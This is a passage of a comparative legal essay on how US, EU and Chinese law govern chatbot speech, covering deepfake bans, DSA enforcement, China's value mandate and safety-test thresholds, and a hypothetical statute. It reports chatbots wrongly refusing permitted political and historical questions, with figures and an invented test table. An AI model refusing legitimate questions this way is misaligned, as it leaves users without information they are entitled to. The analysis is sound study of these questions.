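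The aim is easy to establish. Victims of these images have rights to dignity and private life, and children have a right to protection.

The ban also does not affect the essence of freedom of expression. Someone who despises a minister can still write about her, draw her naked in a cartoon, or generate a realistic image of her clothed.

It is harder to show that the ban is necessary. The ban has to help, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable in the EU on December 3. That was only one day into the ban, too soon to judge it, and a measure can be suitable without succeeding completely. There must also be no equally good alternative. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed new provisions when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. That might have been enough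 for Grok, but the DSA's risk duties do not cover small websites built for this one purpose. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalize the sharing of such images, but this usually helps only after the victim has been exposed.

The final step is to weigh the gain against the loss. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) suggests how the Strasbourg court might do this. An Austrian court had banned a painting that showed public figures naked in sexual positions, with newspaper photographs of their faces stuck on painted bodies. The Strasbourg court ruled 4–3 for the artists' association because the painting was an obvious caricature. The EU's ban would probably survive. It excludes cartoonish and physically impossible depictions, so it would not cover that painting. It is also less strict than Minnesota's, which penalizes companies regardless of fault. A European provider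 with good safeguards does not break the law when one user defeats them, though it must correct the problem once it knows about it.

A demand about political slant would probably fail the same test. Suppose the Commission told OpenAI to make ChatGPT's search answers less critical of EU migration policy, for the sake of civic discourse. OpenAI could not have foreseen that demand from the undefined term "civic discourse". Although protecting elections is a legitimate aim, protecting a policy from criticism is not. Even if voters were getting false information, OpenAI could correct the errors or show its sources without changing the slant of the answers. The Commission would also be restricting political speech, where the court allows the least interference.

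### The duty to protect pluralism

The Convention can also require governments to act, whereas the First Amendment mainly restrains them. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company had won a national television license, but Italy gave it no frequencies for almost ten years while existing broadcasters kept theirs. The Strasbourg court held that a state has a positive duty to create a legal framework that guarantees effective pluralism in broadcasting. The Charter similarly requires respect for media pluralism.

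This duty makes balance a legitimate aim, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Moody* did not let Texas pursue it by changing private platforms' feeds. *NIT v. Moldova* (2022) shows how far a European state can go. NIT, a private television channel that broadcast nationwide, supported the Communist Party, then in opposition. Moldovan law required broadcasters to give political parties balanced news coverage. The regulator found that NIT's bulletins favored the Communists and attacked the government. It revoked the channel's license in 2012, after a series of lighter penalties had not changed NIT's behavior.

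The Strasbourg court upheld the revocation by 14 votes to 3. It distinguished pluralism among outlets, where each may take a side, from pluralism within a single outlet, and accepted that a state may require both. Moldova's rule was strict, but few national frequencies were available at the time, and NIT reached the whole country. The court also relied on procedural safeguards. The regulator had monitored the bulletins and explained its findings, NIT could challenge them in court, and the penalties had increased gradually. NIT could apply for a new license after a year and publish online in the meantime.

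A government that wanted politically balanced chatbots would rely on *NIT*. It could argue that a few assistants now answer as many political questions as national television once did. But Moldova had a limited number of frequencies to allocate, while any number of companies can offer a chatbot, including companies with opposite politics. Balance is also harder to measure in a chatbot, whose answers vary from user to user, than in a bulletin that a regulator can record and time. A balance rule for chatbots is barely arguable in the United States. *NIT* makes one arguable in Europe but does not establish that it would be lawful.

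*Google v. Russia* (2025) marks the other limit. Russian courts had fined Google for leaving videos on YouTube that supported the opposition politician Alexei Navalny or criticized the invasion of Ukraine. Another Russian court ordered Google to restore the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a pro-government channel whose owner was under Western sanctions. The penalty for refusing started at 100,000 rubles a day and doubled every week. Russia had left the Convention system before the judgment but remained answerable for earlier events.

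The Strasbourg court found that the removal orders and the order to carry Tsargrad violated Google's freedom of expression. The videos Google was told to remove were political speech, and the Russian courts had not explained why suppressing them was necessary. They also had not justified forcing Google to host a particular channel under such enormous penalties. European law therefore recognizes a company's right to refuse to carry speech, and a developer could cite the judgment against an order to put a government's message in its model's answers.

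Russia's conduct was extreme, so the judgment gives limited guidance on a mild order with a modest fine. Together with *NIT*, it suggests that judges will look at who benefits from an order and how the state enforces it. Moldova applied a rule that was the same for all parties on paper, although the channel it closed opposed the government. The dissenters' doubts matter here because a regulator whose members owe their jobs to the governing parties can use a neutral rule against the opposition.

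### Whether broad risk duties suppress lawful speech

Critics of the DSA argue that vague duties and large fines lead companies to remove lawful speech. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for doing too little about a risk. A company that removes too much is less exposed to penalties in practice, even though the DSA also protects freedom of expression. The same incentive could lead a developer to make its chatbot refuse difficult political questions.

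The House Judiciary Committee has published much of the critics' evidence. In a 2025 report, it said the phrase "we need to take back our country" was used as an example of illegal hate speech at a Commission workshop. In 2026 it released internal TikTok documents that it said showed the company changing its worldwide content rules to comply with the DSA. The committee's members had already made up their minds about the law, but they released internal company documents, which disputes over government pressure usually lack.

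The critics also have a good example in a letter that Thierry Breton, a member of the Commission, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said its president had not agreed to the letter. An American court might well have treated the letter as jawboning, since Breton was responsible for the law under which the Commission was already investigating X.

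A 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a research center at Vanderbilt University, is harder to interpret. It found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments it examined from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden were legal, depending on the country and platform. But the researchers collected the comments in the summer of 2023, before the DSA's main duties applied. Many of the comments may also have been spam or insults that a platform would remove under any law.

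A different EU law provides the clearest case of companies giving up lawful political speech. When strict transparency rules for political advertising took effect in October 2025, Meta and Google stopped selling such advertisements in the EU. Nobody had ordered them to stop, but they decided that the rules were too complicated to be worth following. Google has also made Gemini refuse many questions about elections, but European law can't be the only reason, because Google did the same in the United States.

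The Commission replies that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, and that companies make more than 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company worried about a regulator can rewrite its terms. A better argument for the Commission is that the DSA lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that companies must reduce. The DSA also requires platforms to give reasons for removals and let users appeal.

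The Commission's enforcement record mostly supports it. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches such as misleading blue checkmarks, not for failing to remove opinions. X and Musk have challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the American government asked to intervene on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesman answered that the EU enforces its rules "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). On December 3, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, and suggested remedies that included verifying advertisers and training reviewers (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach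 of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Some of the changes companies have made protect speech. Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge its moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Other changes have been too weak. xAI announced limits on Grok's image generation in January 2026, but in June *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

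None of these cases shows the Commission ordering a company to suppress a political opinion. They are weaker evidence about changes that companies make on their own to avoid an investigation, and the DSA's safeguards would do little to expose such changes in a chatbot. A user whose Facebook post is removed gets an explanation and a right to appeal, but a user who gets a more evasive answer from ChatGPT gets neither, because OpenAI has not removed anything the user wrote and the rules on appeals do not cover search engines. ChatGPT's designation as a very large service does allow approved researchers to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, including the suppression of lawful speech. They could ask for records of how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's search answers before an election and compare the dates with those of the Commission's requests.

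## China: a duty to uphold core socialist values

Chinese law names the values a chatbot must uphold, which American and European law mostly avoid doing. Since August 15, 2023, Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) has required everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued these national rules with six other government bodies.

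The Chinese Communist Party adopted the twelve core socialist values in 2012. They are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the country; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for individuals. Many people who oppose the party would endorse most of the list, so a developer can't work out from the words alone what its model may say about elections.

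The rest of the article is more specific. The Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, bars services from generating content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. Most governments ban some of this, but a rule against harming the nation's image can cover an accurate account of a famine or a corruption case.

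The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies' software can connect to. They exempt companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore run an unrestricted model for its own analysts without breaching Article 4, and a laboratory can study how a model answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Article 4 is harder to avoid than the American purchasing order that critics have compared with it, because a company would have to give up the whole public market rather than only its government customers.

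The Interim Measures do not expressly address developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies that publish weights usually also run a public chatbot on the same model, so they have a reason to make the model itself comply. If a foreign company offers a noncompliant service to people in China, the CAC can have access to it blocked.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for what its service generates, as if the outputs were its own speech, but gives it no right to choose them. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the content to the authorities.

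### Passing the safety tests

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out how a company can show that it complies with the Interim Measures, which don't explain this themselves. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and keeps most of that document's numbers.

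The standard lists 31 risks. It classes the first eight as content that violates core socialist values, and they closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. For testing purposes, a model therefore upholds the twelve values if it avoids these eight kinds of content. The other 23 risks include discrimination, copyright infringement, defamation and, for services such as medical advice, serious inaccuracy.

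Before collecting training data, a company must check a random sample from each source, such as a website, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". If the source passes, the company may collect the data, but it must then check another sample and filter all of the data before training.

The standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords for this work, updated at least once a week. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Weekly updates would let a company add the name of a protest or a disgraced official soon after the news broke.

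The company also writes questions to test the finished model. The main bank should contain at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks. Another bank has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 it should answer. The third has to cover China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A Chinese chatbot therefore has to talk about the political system without saying anything on the forbidden list. It can't comply by refusing to discuss politics, as it could on some American tests of even-handedness.

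The table shows how an invented chatbot might do on the main tests.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 97%: pass |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.4%: pass |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 93%: pass |
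| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 91.5%: pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%): pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%): fail |

The chatbot fails because it is too cautious. To pass, its developer has to reduce wrongful refusals from 24 to 15 while keeping correct refusals, now at 288, from falling below 285. This is hard because training the model to answer more questions about Chinese history will probably also make it answer a few more about Tiananmen.

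A model can pass the tests even if it fails every question on a single subject. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on separatism, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model that got them all wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points, and the standard allows it to lose ten. Article 4, by contrast, bars services from generating any of the forbidden content.

The thresholds also don't all have the same legal status. The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are requirements in the body of the standard. The other figures in the table, and the sizes of the keyword library and question banks, come from an appendix marked "for reference". The whole document is formally a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that translated the standards, questions how far companies will follow them while rushing to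 release new models.

The 2024 document was stricter in a few ways. It banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and it required a company building on another firm's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. Neither rule is among the 2025 requirements. The 2024 document also required services to act against a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 version lets each company set the number.

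Companies still have a strong practical reason to follow the standard, because it supports the official filing process. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before public launch, according to the think tank CEIAS. American lawyers would call this a prior restraint, a requirement to get official clearance before speaking, which American courts almost never allow.

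Officials also audit the models themselves. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites a Carnegie Endowment report that specialized CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. A model that passed its company's own tests but got every question on separatism wrong would probably fail such an audit. The paper also quotes the CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

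### Why the constitution does not limit the rule

Article 35 of China's constitution promises citizens freedom of speech, and Article 41 gives them the right to criticize any state organ or official. On the text alone, citizens would seem to have a good argument that they may use a chatbot to help them criticize a minister. A developer's position is less certain because both articles refer to citizens, not companies.

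Article 51 provides that citizens may not use their rights to harm the interests of the state, society or the collective, or the lawful rights of others. Unlike European human rights law, it does not require limits on rights to be necessary or proportionate.

A 2018 amendment added to Article 24 that the state advocates core socialist values. The constitution thus endorses an official set of values, whereas *Barnette* bars American officials from prescribing one. A lawyer could reasonably read Article 24 as letting the state advocate these values without letting it force private companies to uphold them, but no Chinese court could strike down Article 4 of the Interim Measures on that ground.

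The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, the power to interpret it, and courts do not strike down laws for violating it. The Supreme People's Court came closest to applying the constitution directly in 2001, when it relied on the right to education in the case of Qi Yuling, whose identity another woman had used to get a school place. The court withdrew that interpretation in 2008. In its 2016 instructions on writing civil judgments, it told judges not to cite the constitution as the basis for a decision, though they may discuss its principles.

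Citizens can ask for a review outside the courts, and such requests have occasionally led to change. In 2003, after a young man named Sun Zhigang died in custody, three legal scholars asked the Standing Committee to review the rules under which police had detained him. The State Council, China's cabinet, withdrew the rules before the committee decided. The State Council could also annul the Interim Measures, since its departments issued them. But the CAC is also the office of the party commission that sets internet policy, so the State Council would be overruling the party on one of its central concerns.

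Companies can go to court over how officials apply the rule. Suppose a local CAC office suspends a chatbot for a month because of an answer about Taiwan. The company can sue under the Administrative Litigation Law to have the suspension revoked. It could argue that the office had no proof that the chatbot gave that answer, ignored the required procedure, exceeded its powers or chose an obviously unreasonable penalty.

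The company could not ask the court to annul Article 4, because the law excludes suits against rules of general application. A plaintiff who challenges a particular decision may also ask the court to examine the document it was based on, but only if that document ranks below formal departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. The company might therefore get a court to disregard a local office's guidance on Taiwan. Few companies are likely to try, since they may need the same officials to accept their next filing.

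Users have even fewer legal options. If a service won't answer a user's question about a protest, the user's complaint is against a private company, but the administrative courts hear only cases against the state. The Interim Measures let users report a service that breaks the rules, but they don't give anyone a right to an answer.

### What researchers have measured

In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. They put each question to almost every model in 100 separate conversations.

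When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. CEIAS gives the range for Chinese models as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key fact. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 6–10% of answers from the American models they scored. Baichuan's and ChatGLM's rates, at about 8%, were within the American range, so the Chinese models differed from the American ones much more consistently in how often they refused to answer than in how often they got facts wrong. In one wrong answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

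The results count against two explanations for the gap other than regulation. If the gap came simply from training on the censored Chinese internet, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the gap came from weaker technology, the Chinese models should have done worse on every subject, yet the gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

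The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least among the Chinese models, which further suggests that regulation may contribute to refusals. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain the difference. They say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The study's figures also don't measure how often Chinese chatbots refuse ordinary questions, because the authors chose most of the questions for their sensitivity. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and even the DeepSeek model predates the November 2025 standard, which requires models to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an attempt to elicit prohibited material. The study therefore can't show whether the limit on wrongful refusals has worked.

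A refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter on the company's servers. The difference matters outside China because a foreign business that downloads the model's weights gets the effects of the training but not the filter.

Filters are easiest to see in the companies' own apps. *Wired* tested DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and watched the app begin a detailed answer about the treatment of Chinese journalists, then erase it. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot end conversations and delete them from the user's history. Their main figures don't include this kind of censorship because Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, so ordinary users may encounter more censorship than the study recorded.

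The best evidence about training comes from copies of a model that run outside the developer's control. When *Wired* ran R1 on its own computer, answers no longer vanished, but the model still showed a bias toward the government's positions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. The center used downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filters can't explain the result. Independent tests would be useful because the department also promotes American AI companies, though the *Wired* and *PNAS Nexus* findings are consistent with the center's.

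Training effects are also reversible. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 further trained to answer such questions, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. This suggests that much of the missing information was still in the model and that fine-tuning had trained it not to answer. Filtering the training data can do more lasting damage, because a model trained on almost no text about Liu Xiaobo may lack the information to identify him.

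Some of the influence reaches models that Chinese law does not govern. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* presents a classifier that distinguished sanitized Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested. It warns that Chinese speakers abroad may receive information shaped for a domestic audience. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that traced Chinese state media through an open training dataset into the answers of American models. The magazine adds that this doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated those companies. An American developer that does nothing about its Chinese training text may thus pass on some of the values that Article 4 requires of its Chinese competitors.

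### The official case and the debate in China

The stated purposes of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organizations. Officials use nearly the same words for newer rules on AI companions, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. CSET is less charitable about the safety standards, which it thinks reflect the leadership's concern that AI could produce content the party finds objectionable.

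*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) makes a fuller case for the Chinese approach, comparing Chinese and American rules on AI companions. Xin, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how to relate to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law, in her view, starts from the premise that users are vulnerable and expects designers to build values into the system, because an artificial relationship also affects the user's family and society.

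Her argument is persuasive when applied to a virtual girlfriend that a lonely teenager can't stop talking to, because somebody has to decide what that product should encourage. It gives much less support to the political part of Article 4. An adult who asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989 isn't vulnerable in the same way, and a model's refusal to answer protects the government's reputation more obviously than it protects the person asking.

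Most of the public debate in China concerns how strictly to apply the rules. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, said that generated content "should embody core socialist values", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). Read literally, that would have applied to all generated content, whatever its subject. The final text puts the duty on the service's providers and users. The Decoder reported other concessions, including dropping a threatened fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and replacing absolute goals with a duty to take effective measures.

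That shift did not extend to the political prohibitions. Under the final text, a provider must take "effective measures" against discrimination and to improve accuracy, so a company that has made a serious effort can defend an occasional failure. The ban on subversive or separatist content has no such qualification.

Legal scholars have also proposed general AI laws that would replace or sit above the current patchwork of rules. By the spring of 2026 there were three such drafts, the latest from Nanjing University, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The Nanjing draft would give rights to people affected by AI and limit the state's own use of it. Two articles in state media replied that year that a national law was premature and would be too rigid for a fast-changing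 technology. Neither side was arguing over whether the party should set the values, a question that would be much riskier for scholars in China to raise.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Labeling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers. The rules resemble the European duty to mark AI content and apply regardless of the content's politics.

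An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. The Interim Measures rely largely on other statutes, including this one, for their penalties. The amendment raised the top fine for a network operator that fails to deal with prohibited content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when the consequences are especially serious. That is far more than the fine the CAC dropped from its 2023 draft.

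The most important addition to China's value mandate is its rules on AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or tools that only answer questions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companions may not generate content that violates core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. They also may not encourage suicide, manipulate users emotionally or offer minors a virtual partner.

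The Interim Measures require lawful sources for training data and ask for data that is true, accurate, objective and diverse, but Article 11 of the companion rules also requires the data itself to comply with core socialist values. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* doubted that companies could put a similar phrase in the draft into practice. A developer can test an answer against a list of prohibited content, but it is hard to say what would make a collection of love letters or medical textbooks comply with those values. Companies will probably apply the keyword lists and sampling rates they already use.

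A companion service must submit a safety assessment before it launches and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has submitted the assessment. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations can bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to suspend the service would be much worse than the fine.

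Enforcement in 2026 has mostly concerned other harms. On September 2, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The state news agency listed the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. But it also said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the country's main chatbots, had tightened their review of training data and outputs. The report doesn't show how much of the tightening affected political answers, and Chinese officials have often applied the label "false information" to inconvenient news.

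The committee behind the 2024 safety requirements published a new version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, and AI Safety in China covered further expert drafts of an AI law in October. China had not enacted a general AI law by early December. If the legislature passes one, that law will outrank the Interim Measures and could make the Article 4 duty statutory or replace it with a narrower one.

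## One invented statute judged under all three systems

Suppose a national legislature passes a short Public Models Act:

1. Every AI model on offer to the public must affirm the nation's founding values.
2. Every such model must treat contested political questions neutrally. The Ministry of Information will audit models each year and may fine developers whose models fail.
3. Developers must publish each model's system prompt and its value specification, the document describing the values they want it to express.
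4. Government agencies may buy only models that satisfy clauses 1 and 2.

Soon afterwards, the minister phones a developer whose chatbot tells users that her rent cap reduced the housing supply. She asks the company to change that answer before its next audit.

The table gives the likely results in December 2026 if the legislature were the US Congress, the parliament of an EU member state or China's National People's Congress. Each entry includes the deciding point, with the degree of confidence in parentheses.

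| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1: founding values | Unlawful: the state may not compel an opinion (high) | Unlawful: milder measures would work (fairly high) | Lawful: no court can annul it (high) |
| Clause 2: neutrality | Unlawful: balance is not a sufficient reason (fairly high) | Probably unlawful: vague terms and a partial auditor (low) | Lawful: no court can annul it (high) |
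| Clause 3: publication | Probably lawful: the duty is mostly factual (moderate) | Lawful if it protects secrets: proportionality (fairly high) | Lawful: no court can annul it (high) |
| Clause 4: purchasing | Mostly lawful: it governs only what agencies buy (moderate) | Lawful for neutrality, doubtful for values: link to the contract (moderate) | Lawful: no court can annul it (high) |
| Phone call | Probably unlawful: an implied threat (moderate) | Unlawful: no legal basis (fairly high) | No remedy: not a formal decision (high) |

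A European developer might escape the first three clauses without a court having to consider free speech. In *Google Ireland v. KommAustria* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a member state may not impose general duties of this kind on online services established in another member state. The European results therefore assume that the developer is based in the country that passed the act.

### Affirming the founding values

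In the United States, the developer must first persuade a court that the model's outputs, or the choices behind them, are the developer's own speech. If it succeeds, *Barnette* and *Wooley* decide the case in the developer's favor. Nearly universal support for the founding values would not help the government, since most Americans also respected the flag when *Barnette* was decided.

If the court decides that the outputs are not the developer's speech, users could still object that the statute violates their right as listeners to receive information. Requiring a model to add a message can deprive them of information, because a model that must always affirm the founders' view of property cannot write a good essay against it for a student who asks for one.

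A European court would probably find that the statute fails the necessity test, because the state can teach its values in schools and explain them on its own websites without changing anyone's chatbot. *Google v. Russia* would give the developer some further support.

In China, Article 4 of the Interim Measures already imposes a similar duty. A developer could contest a particular penalty in court, but not the clause.

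### Neutrality as a ministry defines it

Clause 2 would probably fail in the United States under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, because *Moody v. NetChoice* rejected achieving a better balance of opinion as a reason for changing private expression. The clause is also vague, since it does not define "contested" or "neutrally" and lets the ministry set the test. Defining those terms better would fix the vagueness, but the clause would probably still fail scrutiny.

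The European result is the least certain in the table. *NIT v. Moldova* allows a state to pursue balance in broadcasting, and a court might extend that reasoning to a few dominant chatbots. But the developer cannot foresee what the ministry will count as neutral, and a minister with policies to defend should not control the audit. If an independent regulator applied published criteria and started with warnings, the clause would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

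China's legislature could enact the clause, but it would conflict with Article 4, because no model can be neutral about one-party rule while upholding the official values. Officials would probably resolve the conflict by treating one-party rule as settled. The neutrality duty would then cover only subjects where officials already tolerate disagreement.

### Publishing prompts and specifications

An American developer would probably lose a challenge to clause 3 if the court treated the duty as a factual disclosure under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws help people make decisions both as consumers and as citizens. The point about consumers helps the government more, because both tests concern commercial speech.

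Clause 3 has a weakness that California's training-data law lacks. The trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta* found no plan in that law to regulate or censor models, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. Clauses 1 and 2 of the Public Models Act contain such a plan, and the ministry could search the published specifications for violations. Clause 3 would be safer in a separate law.

In Europe, the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so a further disclosure duty would not be unusual. It would need exceptions for trade secrets and security instructions. China could also adopt clause 3, but officials seem very unlikely to want to, because a published prompt might list the subjects the chatbot must avoid.

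### Buying only approved models

Clause 4 is mostly lawful in the United States under *Rust v. Sullivan*, because it sets requirements for a product without requiring the vendor to profess anything. The vendor must remain free to sell a different model to everyone else. Clauses 1 and 2 would prevent that, but a court would probably strike them down and leave clause 4 in force for agency purchases.

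EU purchasing law requires contract conditions to relate to what the agency is buying. Neutrality relates closely to a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about benefits. It is harder to see why software that sorts tax forms should affirm the founding values.

Clause 4 would add more to China's existing rules than clause 1 would. Article 4 does not currently cover an agency's internal system, and clause 4 would place such a system under a value mandate.

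### The minister's call

The minister runs the audits and mentioned one while asking for a favor, so under *Vullo* an American court could reasonably treat her request as a threat. If she hadn't mentioned the audit, the case would be much closer. The developer would also have to show that the answer was protected speech. Users would probably lack standing under *Murthy*, even if the company changed the answer the next morning.

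If the developer refused and an agency then dropped its product, the developer would need to bring a retaliation claim. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, as described in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it would have to prove that the agency dropped the product because of its speech. Clause 4 would make that much harder, since the agency could reply that the model had failed the neutrality test.

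A European court could rule against the government at the first step, because no law authorizes a minister to choose a chatbot's answers. The developer would still need evidence that the call influenced it. In China, a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court bars administrative lawsuits over nonbinding official guidance, so a company would need a formal order before it could sue.

### Redrafting the act

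Each provision can be rewritten so that it would probably survive in the United States and Europe, but every rewrite gives up something the drafter wanted. In China, Article 4 would still apply to public chatbots under a narrower act unless the legislature replaced that article.

**Clause 1**, which covers only government deployments, reads, "A chatbot that an agency uses to speak for the government must explain and support the nation's founding values when users ask about them."

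The government may take sides in its own speech, so this version is very likely lawful. However, it would not cover any commercial chatbots, which is where most people would ask such questions. Requiring private developers to display a notice about the values would be a legally risky way to reach those people. Judge William Martínez paused Colorado's social media warnings on November 6, 2025, because he found that the required pop-ups went beyond a health notice and compelled speech (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A patriotic notice would be even harder to defend as factual.

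A factual disclosure requirement replaces Clause 2: "A developer that advertises its model as politically neutral must publish the tests on which it bases that claim, with the results."

This version regulates claims about a product but not the opinions the product expresses. It fits the narrowest part of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), where the agency accepts that a company may avoid deceiving customers by truthfully describing its model's aims. The drafter loses all control over openly partisan models and developers that don't claim neutrality. A developer could also choose a test that favors its model.

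The drafter could instead address a defined harm by requiring developers to correct false information about voting dates, polling places or procedures once they know their models are giving it out. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, the Supreme Court did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. A duty to correct known errors goes somewhat further, because a chatbot's mistakes are usually unintentional. But an official can check a polling date without judging anyone's politics. This version would not address slant, however.

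**Clause 3**, limited to existing documents, reads: "The developer of a chatbot with more than ten million monthly users must publish its system prompt and any value specification it already uses. It may redact trade secrets and security instructions."

The original clause could be read as requiring every developer to write a value specification. This version removes that problem and spares small businesses. However, the drafter loses information about unwritten values that a model picks up in training, and a developer could avoid publishing a specification by not writing one. The drafter also cannot ask for positions on named political topics without conflicting with *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

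A duty to disclose facts is easiest to defend when the company already knows them. Connecticut, for example, has required employers since October 1 to disclose whether layoffs involved AI (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

**Clause 4**, separated from the public market, reads: "An agency may require neutrality in a model that it uses to communicate with the public. The vendor may sell other models on any terms, and must have a reasonable time to correct a failure."

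The budget office's memo on the federal order against "woke AI" contains useful limits for such a clause. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration and does not cover the regulation of private uses. It will expire in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has made it mandatory purchasing policy across the department.

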